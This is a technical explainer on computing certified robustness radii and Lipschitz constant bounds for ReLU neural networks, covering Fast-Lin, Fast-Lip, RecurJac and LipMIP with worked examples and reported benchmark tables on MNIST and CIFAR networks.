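The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line has the same slope and passes through the origin. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 also lies below the ReLU, and another choice can give a tighter bound. Weng and colleagues chose parallel lines for speed, because they can then use the same slopes to compute both the upper and lower bounds on the output.

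The algorithm replaces each ReLU with one of its lines, starting from the last hidden layer. To bound the output from below, it uses the lower line where the neuron has a positive weight in the output and the upper line where it has a negative weight. For an upper bound it makes the opposite choice. The result is a linear expression in the values of the layer before. Repeating the step back to the input gives

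a · x + c ≤ f(x) ≤ a · x + c′.

Both sides have the same coefficients a and differ only in the constants. For a network with m layers, a is the product

a = w D_{m−1} W_{m−1} ⋯ D₁ W₁.

Here w is the last layer's row of weights for the lead, which is the row for the predicted class minus the row for the rival. Each D is a diagonal matrix with 1 for a neuron that is always on, 0 for one that is always off, and u/(u − l) for an uncertain one. Over a ball of radius ε around x₀, the left-hand side cannot fall below

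a · x₀ + c − ε‖a‖_q.

A formula therefore replaces the numerical optimisation that other methods need.

Fast-Lin computes the limits l and u for deeper layers with the same procedure. Once it has the first layer's limits, it bounds each neuron in the second layer as if it were an output, then does the same for the third layer, and so on. Wong and Kolter derived the same layer-by-layer procedure from linear programming theory.

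In the example with ε = 0.5, the uncertain neuron has l = −0.5 and u = 1.5, so the slope is 1.5/2 = 0.75. It enters f with a minus sign, so the lower bound on f uses the upper line:

f ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.75(x₁ − x₂ + 0.5) = 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.375.

At (1, 0.5) the right-hand side is 0.75. Its coefficients sum to 2, so it can fall by 0.5 × 2 = 1 within the ball, to −0.25. The true minimum of f is 0, but because this lower bound is negative, Fast-Lin cannot certify this radius and has to try a smaller one.

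Fast-Lin finds the largest radius it can certify by binary search, recomputing all the limits for each ε. In the example, the lower bound on f is 1.25 − 3ε for ε between 0.25 and 0.75. This bound reaches zero at ε = 5/12, so Fast-Lin certifies a radius of about 0.417.

### Fast-Lip: a range for each gradient entry

Where the gradient of the lead exists, it is a product of the same form,

∇f = w Λ_{m−1} W_{m−1} ⋯ Λ₁ W₁,

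but each diagonal entry of Λ is now the derivative of a ReLU. It is 1 for a neuron that is always on and 0 for one that is always off. For an uncertain neuron it may be either, and Fast-Lip allows the interval [0, 1]. The interval also covers the kink at zero, where Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, define the generalised derivative as every value from 0 to 1.

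Checking every on/off pattern would take too long, so Fast-Lip finds the range of each gradient entry separately. With one hidden layer, each neuron contributes the product of its output weight, input weight and derivative to the entry. The always-on neurons contribute a fixed sum. Fast-Lip gets the top of the range by adding only the positive contributions of the uncertain neurons to this sum, and the bottom by adding only the negative ones.

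In the example, let s be the derivative of the uncertain neuron. Then

∇f = (1, 1) − s(1, −1) = (1 − s, 1 + s).

As s runs from 0 to 1, the first entry ranges over [0, 1] and the second over [1, 2]. Fast-Lip takes the largest absolute value of each entry, 1 and 2, and then the dual norm of the resulting vector. For l∞ perturbations this is the l1 norm, so L is at most 1 + 2 = 3. The lead is 1, and the certified radius is min(0.5, 1/3) ≈ 0.333.

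Changing the ball's radius R doesn't help in this case. Up to R = 0.25, both neurons are on throughout the ball, the gradient is (0, 2) and the constant is 2. The ratio is 0.5, but the cap limits the certified radius to 0.25. Just beyond R = 0.25, the second neuron becomes uncertain and the bound on L jumps to 3.

For deeper networks, Fast-Lip passes the ranges from layer to layer. It multiplies the range for an always-on neuron by the next layer's weight. For an uncertain neuron, it first widens the range to include zero, since the neuron may be off. After the last layer, it again takes the largest absolute value each entry can have, and then the dual norm of those values.

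### What each method loses

For comparison, multiplying the layers' norms gives a product bound of 4. In l∞, the norm of a matrix is the largest sum of absolute values in any row, which is 2 for both layers of the example.

| Method | Bound on L | Certified l∞ radius at (1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the layers' norms | 4 | 0.25 |
| Fast-Lip, R = 0.5 | 3 | 0.333 |
| Fast-Lin | not computed | 0.417 |
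| Exact local constant, R = 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

The product bound does not account for the same perturbation acting on both neurons. Lowering both inputs by ε lowers the first neuron's value by 2ε but leaves the second unchanged. Raising x₁ and lowering x₂ by ε changes the second by 2ε but leaves the first unchanged. Reaching the bound of 4 would require one perturbation to lower the first value by 2ε and raise the second by 2ε, which is impossible.

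Fast-Lip avoids that error because it multiplies the weights out before taking a norm. Its bound is still loose because it bounds each gradient entry separately. The two entries can't reach their maxima of 1 and 2 together, since the first requires the uncertain neuron to be off and the second requires it to be on. The true gradient (1 − s, 1 + s) has an l1 norm of 2 for every s, so dividing the lead by this exact constant would certify the whole input margin.

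Weng and colleagues also derive a simpler bound that adds the norm of the always-on part of the gradient to the norms of the uncertain neurons' parts. They expected it to be looser than Fast-Lip. In the example, it gives 2 + 2 = 4, no better than the product of the norms.

Fast-Lin uses one slope for the uncertain neuron in both coefficients, so it keeps the connection that Fast-Lip loses. At ε = 0.5, its coefficients are 1 − 0.75 and 1 + 0.75, which sum to 2, as the components of the true gradient do. Its bound is still loose because it replaces the ReLU with a line that can lie above it. At ε = 5/12, the lower bound reaches zero at the corner where both inputs have fallen by 5/12, although the true lead there is 0.167. The uncertain neuron receives and outputs 0.5 at that corner, but the upper line gives 0.667.

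### Certified radii and running times

Weng and colleagues tested both algorithms on fully connected networks for MNIST and CIFAR images. They averaged the results over 100 correctly classified test images and usually asked how far an image is from one particular wrong class. The table gives their l∞ results for a randomly chosen wrong class. "3 × 1,024" means three layers with 1,024 neurons each. The linear-programming method encloses each uncertain ReLU in a triangle and then optimises over all the triangles together.

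| Network | Product of norms | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | Linear programming | Exact margin | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 2 × 20 | – | 0.0270 | 0.0309 | 0.0319 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 |
| MNIST 3 × 20 | – | 0.0142 | 0.0229 | 0.0241 | 0.0682 | 0.0811 |
| MNIST 2 × 1,024 | 0.0026 | 0.0251 | 0.0308 | 0.0339 | – | 0.129 |
| MNIST 3 × 1,024 | 0.00007 | 0.0124 | 0.0222 | 0.0243 | – | 0.148 |
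| MNIST 4 × 1,024 | 0.00001 | 0.0026 | 0.0082 | – | – | 0.130 |
| CIFAR 5 × 2,048 | 0.00000 | 0.0003 | 0.0017 | – | – | 0.0235 |
| CIFAR 6 × 2,048 | 0.00000 | 0.00007 | 0.0009 | – | – | 0.0187 |
| CIFAR 7 × 1,024 | 0.00000 | 0.00008 | 0.0013 | – | – | 0.0218 |

The exact margins come from Reluplex, a solver that splits the problem into cases according to which neurons are on. It could handle only the two smallest networks, where the true margin was 2.5 and 3 times the radius certified by Fast-Lin. Weng and colleagues describe the gap for both of their methods as two to three times, but this understates the gap for Fast-Lip, since the true margin on the three-layer network was 4.8 times its radius.

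Linear programming gave radii only slightly larger than Fast-Lin's. On the smallest network, a version that solved a separate linear program for every neuron gave the same 0.0319. So most of the gap to the true margin on that network comes from relaxing each ReLU separately, which the linear programs also do, and little comes from Fast-Lin's parallel lines.

The main advantage of Fast-Lin and Fast-Lip was speed. On one processor core, Fast-Lin took about 3 milliseconds per image on the smallest network, while Reluplex took 38 seconds. Adding a third layer of 20 neurons doubled Fast-Lin's time to 6 milliseconds and raised Reluplex's to 11.6 hours. On the 3 × 1,024 network, Fast-Lin and Fast-Lip each took about 1.1 seconds, while linear programming took 53 seconds. On the largest CIFAR network, which had six layers of 2,048 neurons, Fast-Lin took 37 seconds and Fast-Lip took two minutes.

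The average certified radii for the CIFAR networks in the table are all smaller than the step between neighbouring brightness levels in an 8-bit image, which is 1/255 ≈ 0.0039 if pixel values span the usual range of 1. A typical guarantee therefore doesn't cover even the smallest change that such an image can store, although the best attack needed changes of five or six levels.

Which algorithm does better also depends on the norm. For l1 perturbations on the 2 × 1,024 network, Fast-Lip certified 5.10, more than Fast-Lin's 3.88 and even linear programming's 4.47. This is because the dual of the l1 norm is the l∞ norm, which depends only on the largest gradient entry. Fast-Lip therefore no longer adds up entries that need the same neuron to be both on and off, so with one hidden layer, bounding each entry separately doesn't loosen the bound. With a third layer, Fast-Lip certified 2.26, less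 than Fast-Lin's 2.60.

In l2, Fast-Lip sometimes certified a smaller radius than the product of the layers' norms. On the 4 × 1,024 network, the product certified a radius of 0.177 and Fast-Lip 0.065, and the product also certified the larger radius on the six-layer CIFAR network. These results are exceptions to Weng and colleagues' statement that Fast-Lip outperforms the product bound because it is local. The exact local constant cannot exceed the global one, but a loose bound on the local constant can exceed a tighter bound on the global one. Since both radii are proven, a user can compute both and keep the larger.

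The algorithms also gave larger radii for networks trained to resist attacks. Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, raised Fast-Lin's radius on a 4 × 1,024 network from 0.0082 to 0.112, a factor of 14. It raised Fast-Lip's radius from 0.0015 to 0.050, a factor of 35. The true margin grew by a single factor, so at least one of these increases partly reflects a change in the bound's tightness. The adversarial training used perturbations of size 0.3. Weng and colleagues describe Fast-Lin's bounds as close to that size, but the largest average they report for a random wrong class is 0.173, on a three-layer network.

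### Why Fast-Lip weakens with depth

Fast-Lin's radius for the 2 × 1,024 MNIST network was 1.2 times Fast-Lip's. The ratio rose to about 3 with four layers and 17 with seven. If the distance found by the best attack is taken as the true margin, Fast-Lip's radius was five times too small at two layers and about 270 times too small at seven.

Weng and colleagues attribute this to the last few layers, where most neurons are likely to be uncertain. Fast-Lin relaxes the ReLU at every layer, so its limits grow wider with depth. Wider limits make more neurons uncertain, and each uncertain neuron can widen the ranges of the gradient entries.

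Fast-Lip is also more sensitive than Fast-Lin to neurons that are only just uncertain. Suppose a neuron's value lies between −0.01 and 1. Fast-Lin's two lines have slope 0.99 and are less than 0.01 apart, so the neuron adds almost no error. In Fast-Lip, the neuron's derivative may be anything from 0 to 1, as if the neuron were off in half of the ball. In the example, this effect in a single neuron caused the jump from 2 to 3 as soon as R passed 0.25.

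Finally, the errors from treating entries separately build up from layer to layer. Suppose the example network gets another layer with two new neurons. Both receive f plus a constant large enough to keep them on, and the new output is the first neuron minus the second. This output never changes within the ball, so its exact local constant is 0. But Fast-Lip works forward from the input and gives each neuron the ranges [0, 1] and [1, 2] for the two entries of its gradient. Subtracting these ranges as if they were independent gives [−1, 1] for each entry and a bound of 2 on the constant. Fast-Lin combines the coefficients before it takes a norm, so the two contributions cancel and it finds that the output is constant.

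Weng and colleagues also describe a version of Fast-Lip that works backward from the output, which is faster because a classifier has far fewer outputs than inputs. This version would find the cancellation in this example, but it has the same weakness when the later neurons are uncertain.

Zhang and colleagues judge that Fast-Lip gives useful radii only for networks with fewer than four layers. Their algorithm, RecurJac, also works layer by layer, but it settles some of the uncertain derivatives by using gradient entries whose sign is already known.

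## RecurJac: bounding the Jacobian recursively

RecurJac computes lower and upper bounds on every entry of a network's Jacobian, valid for all inputs in a ball, and derives a local Lipschitz constant from them. Zhang and colleagues released it in 2018 and published it at the AAAI conference in 2019. When an entry's sign is known, the algorithm can fix the derivative of a neighbouring neuron, even if that neuron is uncertain, and multiply together the weights on either side of it before computing any other bounds.

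### Derivative ranges

As before, the Jacobian of a network with m layers is a product,

J = W_m Λ_{m−1} W_{m−1} ⋯ Λ₁ W₁,

in which only the activation derivatives in the diagonal matrices Λ vary within the ball. RecurJac accepts pre-activation bounds from any method that computes valid ones. Zhang and colleagues used CROWN, which extends Fast-Lin's idea of enclosing an activation between two lines to functions other than ReLU.

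The pre-activation bounds l and u give a range for each neuron's derivative:

- For ReLU, the ranges are the same as in Fast-Lip: 1 for always on, 0 for always off and [0, 1] for uncertain.
- Leaky ReLU has a small slope α on the negative side instead of 0, so the three cases give 1, α and [α, 1].
- Sigmoid, tanh and arctan are steepest at zero and flatten on both sides. If l and u have the same sign, the derivatives at l and u are the ends of the range. If zero lies between them, the largest derivative is the one at zero and the smallest is the one at whichever limit is farther from zero. A sigmoid neuron with limits −1 and 3 has a derivative between about 0.045 and 0.25.

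Unlike a ReLU neuron that stays on or off, a sigmoid neuron almost always adds some uncertainty, though the range may be narrow.

The algorithm requires that the derivative is never negative and never exceeds some constant. Zhang and colleagues write that this covers all common activation functions. It does not cover GELU, whose graph slopes slightly downward over part of the negative side. Max-pooling also needs special treatment because it acts on several neurons at once, but one can rewrite it with ReLUs:

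max(h₁, h₂) = ReLU(h₁ − h₂) + ReLU(h₂) − ReLU(−h₂).

Repeating this for larger groups adds a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the group size.

### The backward recursion

Let Y_l be the part of the product from the output back to layer l,

Y_l = W_m Λ_{m−1} ⋯ Λ_l W_l.

Y_l contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the values that enter layer l, and Y₁ is the whole Jacobian. For simplicity, suppose the network has one output, so each Y_l is a single row. If there are several outputs, the algorithm runs once for each one.

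The last matrix, Y_m = W_m, is known exactly. The next one has the entries

(Y_{m−1})_k = Σ_r (W_m)_r λ_r (W_{m−1})_{r,k},

where λ_r is the derivative of neuron r. As Fast-Lip does with one hidden layer, RecurJac gets the upper limit by using the largest possible λ_r where the product of the weights is positive and the smallest where it is negative. It does the reverse for the lower limit. For a network with two layers the calculation stops here.

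In a deeper network, the next step back is

(Y_{l−1})_k = Σ_r (Y_l)_r λ_r (W_{l−1})_{r,k}.

Now only lower and upper bounds on (Y_l)_r are available. The simplest approach, the naive step, combines these bounds with the ranges of the derivatives as if every term could vary independently. RecurJac does this only for terms where the bounds on (Y_l)_r lie on both sides of zero.

For the other terms, (Y_l)_r keeps one sign throughout the ball. The sign of each term then depends only on known quantities, so RecurJac can again choose the derivative that makes the term largest or smallest. With λ_r now a fixed number, it replaces (Y_l)_r by its definition and merges the two weight matrices:

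Ŵ_{i,k} = Σ_r (W_l)_{i,r} λ_r (W_{l−1})_{r,k}.

The sum runs over the neurons whose entries have a settled sign. RecurJac still has to bound Y_{l+1} Λ_l Ŵ, which has the same form as Y_l but with Ŵ in place of W_l, so it is the Jacobian of a network one layer shallower. RecurJac applies the same procedure to this shallower network and repeats until it reaches the last hidden layer. It then adds the limits for the terms with unsettled signs.

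The lower limit uses the opposite derivatives, so it needs its own merged matrix. According to Zhang and colleagues, RecurJac requires at most m times as much computation as Fast-Lip in total.

RecurJac fixes the derivative at the worst case for the upper or lower limit of one entry, and it may choose the opposite value for the same neuron when it bounds another entry. The fixed value therefore doesn't mean that the neuron is on or off throughout the ball.

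### How merging lets terms cancel

A network with one input shows the effect. On the interval from −1 to 1, let

f(x) = ReLU(ReLU(2x + 3) + ReLU(−x + 3) − 6).

The first-layer neurons receive values in [1, 5] and [2, 4], so both are always on. The second-layer neuron therefore receives (2x + 3) + (−x + 3) − 6 = x. It is uncertain because x may have either sign. On this interval f(x) is ReLU(x), whose slope is 0 or 1, so the exact local constant is 1.

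Let s be the derivative of the second-layer neuron. The output's derivatives with respect to the two first-layer neurons are both s, so each lies in [0, 1]. The naive step multiplies the first range by 2 and the second by −1, then adds them to get a slope range of [−1, 2] and a constant of 2. A slope of 2 would require the second-layer neuron to be on for the first path and off for the second.

Neither derivative can be negative, so RecurJac merges the layers instead. The merged weight is 1 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 1, and the remaining network has a single hidden neuron with slope s × 1. This slope lies in [0, 1], so the constant is 1, which is exact. Merging helps because it adds the 2 and the −1 before multiplying by the range for s. Multiplying each by its own copy of that range first would lose the cancellation.

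The known sign matters more when a first-layer neuron is uncertain too. If the neuron with weight −1 had a derivative t anywhere in [0, 1], the slope would be s(2 − t). Because s is never negative, the slope would be largest at t = 0 and smallest at t = 1. RecurJac would then use merged weights of 2 for the upper limit and 1 for the lower limit, giving a range of [0, 2]. The naive step would still give [−1, 2].

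In this example, RecurJac improves on the naive backward step but not on Fast-Lip. Fast-Lip works forward from the input, so it also adds 2 and −1 before it reaches the uncertain neuron and gets [0, 1]. Working forward can still give a loose bound, as in the earlier network that subtracts two identical copies of ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The output of that network never changes, yet Fast-Lip gives a constant of 2. RecurJac finds the correct constant of 0 because it starts at the output, where the two copies cancel in the first step.

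### Forward versions

RecurJac can also run forward. Transposing the product reverses the order of its factors, so the same algorithm starts from the first layer. Pre-activation bounds are tightest in the early layers, so the forward version starts with tighter bounds. Zhang and colleagues found that its final Jacobian bounds are typically a little tighter too.

The forward version needs more computing resources for an image classifier, because it treats each input separately, while the backward version treats each output separately, and there are far more pixels than classes. Zhang and colleagues call the backward version RecurJac-B and tested two forward versions. RecurJac-F0 keeps limits for the derivatives with respect to every input. RecurJac-F1 starts after the first layer and keeps limits only for the derivatives with respect to that layer's neurons, which saves memory when the layer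 is smaller than the input.

### From entry limits to a constant

Once every entry of the Jacobian has a lower and an upper bound, RecurJac can bound the local Lipschitz constant as Fast-Lip does, by taking a norm of the entries' largest possible absolute values. This works in any lp norm but assumes that all entries can reach these values at the same input.

For l∞ perturbations, Zhang and colleagues avoid part of that loss. The l∞ constant of one output is the sum of the absolute values of its derivatives. If a derivative never changes sign, its absolute value is either the derivative itself or its negative. RecurJac can therefore combine all such derivatives into a single expression, merge the weights, and bound the sum as a whole. It uses separate maxima only for the remaining derivatives.

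This removes Fast-Lip's error on f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) around (1, 0.5). The gradient there is (1 − s, 1 + s), where s is the derivative of the uncertain second neuron, and Fast-Lip added the separate maxima 1 and 2 to get 3. Neither entry can be negative, so RecurJac first adds up the input weights of each neuron. The sum is 1 + 1 = 2 for the first neuron and 1 − 1 = 0 for the second, so the uncertain neuron drops out and the constant is 2, which is exact. This shortcut isn't available in l2, where the entry limits for a ball of radius 0.5 give √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24, while the exact constant is 2.

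Certified radii can improve further because a smaller ball has a smaller constant. Write L(t) for the local constant of the lead g on the ball of radius t around x₀. For every x within distance R of x₀,

|g(x) − g(x₀)| ≤ ∫₀ᴿ L(t) dt ≤ R · L(R).

To prove this, Zhang and colleagues cut the line from x₀ to x into short pieces. A piece that ends at distance t lies inside the ball of radius t, so the lead changes along it by at most L(t) times its length. Adding up these bounds gives the integral. The certified radius is the largest R for which the integral is smaller than the lead at x₀.

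In the earlier example with one input, the lead stays at 1 up to a distance of 1, then falls by 10 per unit. The ratio of lead to constant, capped at R, certified a distance of at most 1. The integral is zero up to a distance of 1 and then grows by 10 per unit, so it reaches the lead at 1.1, exactly where the decision changes. In practice, RecurJac computes the constant for a limited number of radii and uses the value at the outer end of each step. This cannot underestimate the integral, so the guarantee remains valid.

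### Constants on MNIST and CIFAR networks

Zhang and colleagues computed constants for four fully connected networks:

- an MNIST network with 10 layers, leaky ReLU and 20 neurons per hidden layer;
- an MNIST network with 5 layers, tanh and 50 neurons per hidden layer;
- an MNIST network with 7 layers and ReLU, whose hidden layers shrink from 1,024 neurons to 32;
- a CIFAR network with 10 layers and ReLU, whose hidden layers shrink from 2,048 neurons to 128.

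They picked one image at random from each dataset and bounded the constant on l∞ balls around it, with radii from 0.001 to 1. They compared RecurJac with Fast-Lip, which they extended to leaky ReLU, and with the product of the layers' norms. The tanh network had no Fast-Lip baseline because Fast-Lip doesn't handle tanh.

For small balls, RecurJac's constants were up to two orders of magnitude smaller than Fast-Lip's. As R grew, the constants rose and then levelled off once every neuron was uncertain, because every derivative then had its widest possible range and enlarging the ball no longer affected the bound. The value at which they levelled off is therefore a global Lipschitz constant, and it was still orders of magnitude below the product of the layers' norms.

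These curves come from a single image per dataset, so they don't show how much the gap varies between inputs. They also compare upper bounds only with each other, so a bound 100 times smaller than Fast-Lip's may still be far above the exact constant.

On the CIFAR network, Zhang and colleagues measured the following average times for one local constant on one processor core:

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
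| Fast-Lip | 2.4 seconds |
| RecurJac-B | 10.5 seconds |
| RecurJac-F0 | 1 hour |
| RecurJac-F1 | 5 hours |

The backward version took a little over four times as long as Fast-Lip, well within the tenfold limit for a ten-layer network. RecurJac-F0 took about 340 times as long as the backward version, roughly as expected, since a CIFAR image has 3,072 input values and the network has 10 outputs. RecurJac-F1 saved memory but was even slower. The forward versions gave better constants in some cases, including the tanh network, but Zhang and colleagues recommend the backward version for image classifiers.

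### Certified radii

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the integral, with 30 steps, to compute certified l∞ radii for MNIST networks with 1,024 neurons per hidden layer. One version of each network had ordinary training. The other had adversarial training with perturbations of up to 0.3. For each of 100 images, they asked how far it provably lies from the runner-up class, from a random wrong class, and from the class with the lowest score. The averages were:

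| Network and training | Method | Runner-up | Random | Least likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, ordinary | RecurJac | 0.0226 | 0.0287 | 0.0321 |
| | Fast-Lip | 0.0180 | 0.0237 | 0.0272 |
| 3 layers, adversarial | RecurJac | 0.116 | 0.138 | 0.162 |
| | Fast-Lip | 0.096 | 0.118 | 0.141 |
| 4 layers, ordinary | RecurJac | 0.0210 | 0.0240 | 0.0252 |
| | Fast-Lip | 0.0160 | 0.0188 | 0.0202 |
| 4 layers, adversarial | RecurJac | 0.074 | 0.086 | 0.099 |
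| | Fast-Lip | 0.042 | 0.053 | 0.064 |

RecurJac certified a larger radius in every case, but the gains were modest compared with the gap in the constants. The gains ranged from 15% to 25% with three layers and from 25% to 74% with four. The networks on which the constants differed by orders of magnitude had 7 or 10 layers, and Zhang and colleagues report no certified radii for those.

The Fast-Lip radii are also much larger than those Weng and colleagues reported for networks of the same size. For a random wrong class and four layers, they found a radius of 0.0026, compared with 0.0188 here. Differences in training may explain some of this gap, and so may the integral, if Zhang and colleagues applied it to both methods. In the two-neuron example, Fast-Lip's bounds on the constant are 2 up to a radius of 0.25 and 3 beyond it. With these bounds, the integral gives a certified radius of 0.417,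 while the plain ratio gives 0.333.

Zhang and colleagues note that the adversarially trained networks have radii closer to 0.3 and take this as a sign that the training works. The largest average radius is still about half of 0.3. Without an attack on the same networks, we cannot tell how much of the remaining gap comes from the networks and how much from loose bounds.

### Regions without stationary points

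Bounds on the Jacobian's entries can also show that a ball contains no stationary points. These are inputs where the gradient is zero, and a search that follows the gradient can get stuck at them. If the bounds show that at least one gradient entry keeps its sign throughout the ball, the ball contains none.

Zhang and colleagues trained leaky-ReLU networks with 2 to 10 layers on MNIST and took 500 images of the digit 1. For each image, they used RecurJac to find the largest surrounding ball in which they could prove that the score for class 1 has no stationary point. The ball was infinite for two layers, and its radius shrank steadily as layers were added. They infer that the best adversarial example becomes harder to find as networks get deeper. But the radius is only a lower bound, and RecurJac's bounds on the Jacobian's entries also loosen with depth, so part of the decline may come from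 RecurJac and not from the networks.

### When the bounds become loose

RecurJac loses its advantage where it cannot settle the signs. A small change to the one-input example makes this visible. Let u = ReLU(2x + 3) + ReLU(−x + 3) − 6, which equals x on the interval from −1 to 1, and let

g(x) = ReLU(u) − 2 ReLU(u − 0.5).

This function is flat up to x = 0, rises with slope 1 up to 0.5 and then falls with slope −1, so its exact Lipschitz constant is 1. Let s and t be the derivatives of the two second-layer neurons. The output's derivative with respect to each first-layer neuron is s − 2t, which RecurJac bounds to [−2, 1]. Because this range contains both positive and negative values, RecurJac falls back on the naive step, which multiplies one copy of the range by 2 and another by −1. Adding the two gives [−5, 4], and so an upper bound of 5 on the constant.

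Shi and colleagues prove that RecurJac is a special case of a more general method. They also point out that RecurJac falls back on ranges in this way even when the neuron is always on. Here both first-layer neurons are always on, so merging their weights would have been valid whatever the sign of s − 2t, and would have given [−2, 1] and a constant of 2. Fast-Lip and the forward version of RecurJac both get that result because they combine the first two layers first.

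The remaining error, from 2 to 1, has a different cause. RecurJac lets each derivative vary independently within its range, so it includes on/off patterns that no input in the ball can produce. A slope of −2, for example, would need the first second-layer neuron to be off while the second is on, but the second is on only when x exceeds 0.5, and then the first is on too. Finding the worst combination is hard even when the derivatives can be chosen independently. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang that maximising the l1 norm of the gradient over all such choices is NP-complete for a ReLU network with one hidden layer.

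Wider layers, more layers and larger balls all make these errors more common, because they leave more neurons uncertain or give their errors more chances to add up. Shi and colleagues measured all three effects on small ReLU networks with 16 inputs, trained on artificial data. They bounded the l∞ constant around a single input:

| Layers | Neurons per hidden layer | R | Product of norms | RecurJac | Smallest bound by any method |
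|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 0.1 | 24.3 | 12.4 | 12.1 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.1 | 33.0 | 20.3 | 16.3 |
| 3 | 128 | 0.1 | 49.4 | 47.2 | 28.7 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.01 | 33.0 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.2 | 33.0 | 65.3 | 27.3 |
| 2 | 32 | 0.1 | 29.3 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
| 4 | 32 | 0.1 | 37.0 | 14.0 | 12.3 |
| 8 | 32 | 0.1 | 180.9 | 195.2 | 30.3 |

RecurJac is nearly exact for the narrowest networks with two or three layers, and for the smallest ball. With 128 neurons per layer it is hardly better than the product of the norms, and with eight layers or a radius of 0.2 it is worse. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, obtained constants far below the product even for large balls. The product was probably a much looser bound on their networks, most of which had wider layers and hundreds or thousands of inputs.

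The original program reached its limits sooner on image networks. It accepted only fully connected networks, so Shi and colleagues had to convert convolutional ones. A converted four-layer network for MNIST took 115 seconds per image, and the networks for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, were too large for it. Shi and colleagues therefore rebuilt RecurJac's bounds in their own software. For a six-layer TinyImageNet network, the rebuilt version gave an average constant of about 714,000, which was far below the product of the norms, about 87 million, but 28 times the 25,000 that their own method proved.

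## How close the computed bounds come to the true constant

The bounds of about 714,000 and 25,000 for the six-layer TinyImageNet network are both valid, but neither shows how close it is to the exact constant. Researchers can check a bound against the exact constant only on networks small enough to calculate it. On larger networks, they can at best place the constant between a certified upper bound and the steepest slope found by sampling.

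### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the exact l2 Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for shallow ReLU networks. Their result left open whether a fast algorithm could always approximate it closely, for example within a factor of two.

Jordan and Dimakis proved that, for l1 and l∞ perturbations, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of d^(1−c) of the exact constant, however small the positive number c. Here d is the size of the network's description, which grows at least in proportion to the number of inputs and neurons. The proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis, which says that no algorithm solves 3SAT, a standard logic problem, in less than exponential time. The theorem describes growth, not particular sizes, but for d = 10,000 and c = 0.1 the factor would be about 4,000. The earlier theorem on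 the input margin excludes only a factor of about 9 for 10,000 neurons.

The proof uses a graph's largest independent set, the largest group of vertices with no two joined by an edge. A fast algorithm that approximated the Lipschitz constant well would also approximate the size of this set, which is one of the hardest quantities to approximate. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) still cites these two hardness results. Both concern the worst case, so they don't rule out good bounds for particular trained networks.

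### LipMIP: an exact method for small networks

Jordan and Dimakis built LipMIP, a method that computes the constant exactly but takes exponential time in the worst case. It uses a solver for mixed-integer programs, which maximises a linear expression under linear inequalities when some variables must be 0 or 1.

Each uncertain neuron gets a variable a, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. If the neuron's pre-activation z has limits l and u, the inequalities

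l(1 − a) ≤ z ≤ ua

allow a = 1 only when z is at least zero and a = 0 only when z is at most zero. The gradient calculation then multiplies a derivative v by a. This product isn't linear, but if v lies between v₋ and v₊, four inequalities force a new variable y to equal it:

v − v₊(1 − a) ≤ y ≤ v − v₋(1 − a) and v₋a ≤ y ≤ v₊a.

The first pair gives y = v when a = 1, and the second gives y = 0 when a = 0. LipMIP computes its limits the same way Fast-Lip does.

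The method is exact because it requires a single input x to produce all the on/off choices in the gradient. For the earlier function g(x) = ReLU(u) − 2 ReLU(u − 0.5), where u equals x on the interval from −1 to 1, RecurJac's bound was 5, although the exact constant is 1. If a and b are 1 when the first and second ReLUs are on and 0 when they are off, the slope is a − 2b. A slope of −2 needs a = 0 and b = 1, but a = 0 requires x ≤ 0 and b = 1 requires x ≥ 0.5. The solver therefore rules out this pattern, leaving slopes of 0, 1 and −1.

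Dropping the requirement that a and b be whole numbers gives a much faster linear program, which Jordan and Dimakis call LipLP. In the example, the inequalities then allow a = 0.5 and b = 1 at x = 0.5. The slope can reach −1.5, so the upper bound is 1.5.

LipMIP works for l1 and l∞ perturbations but not for l2, because the l2 norm of a gradient contains squares. It also has to handle kinks correctly, which ordinary gradient software may not do. For example, the function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x everywhere, so its slope is 1. According to Jordan and Dimakis, the PyTorch library takes the slope of ReLU at zero to be 0, which gives this function a slope of 2 at x = 0. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* reports that PyTorch implementations often use 1, which would give a slope of 0. Jordan and Dimakis prove that, for almost every ReLU network, allowing every value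 from 0 to 1 at each kink gives exactly the right set of slopes. The exceptions are networks like this one, where neurons switch at the same point by coincidence.

A user can stop the solver early and still get a valid upper bound, but this may save little time. On randomly initialised networks with 16 inputs and two hidden layers of 16 neurons, computing the exact constant took an average of 363 seconds. Stopping once the result was guaranteed to within 10% took 356 seconds. Stopping at 100% took 133 seconds but gave a bound almost twice the exact constant.

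### How far off the faster methods were

Jordan and Dimakis used exact constants to measure the errors of other methods, including LipSDP and SeqLip. LipSDP uses semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation over matrices, to find an upper bound on the global l2 constant. SeqLip splits the network into one problem per layer and estimates each layer's largest stretch, taking into account which neurons are on or off. Its search is heuristic, so the result may be too low.

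One test measured the bounds over l∞ balls of radius 0.1, using 20 networks trained to tell the MNIST digits 1 and 7 apart, each with three hidden layers of 20 neurons. The other used networks with ten inputs, trained on artificial data, and covered the whole cube of inputs with coordinates between 0 and 1. The table gives the average error relative to the exact l∞ constant.

| Method | Type of result | MNIST, small balls | Artificial data, whole cube |
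|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of 1,000 sampled slopes | Lower bound | −42% | −33% |
| CLEVER | Estimate | −37% | +28% |
| LipLP | Upper bound | +39% | +362% |
| Fast-Lip | Upper bound | +63% | +388% |
| LipSDP | Upper bound | +114% | +39% |
| SeqLip | Estimate | +120% | +99% |
| Product of the layers' norms | Upper bound | +213% | +997% |

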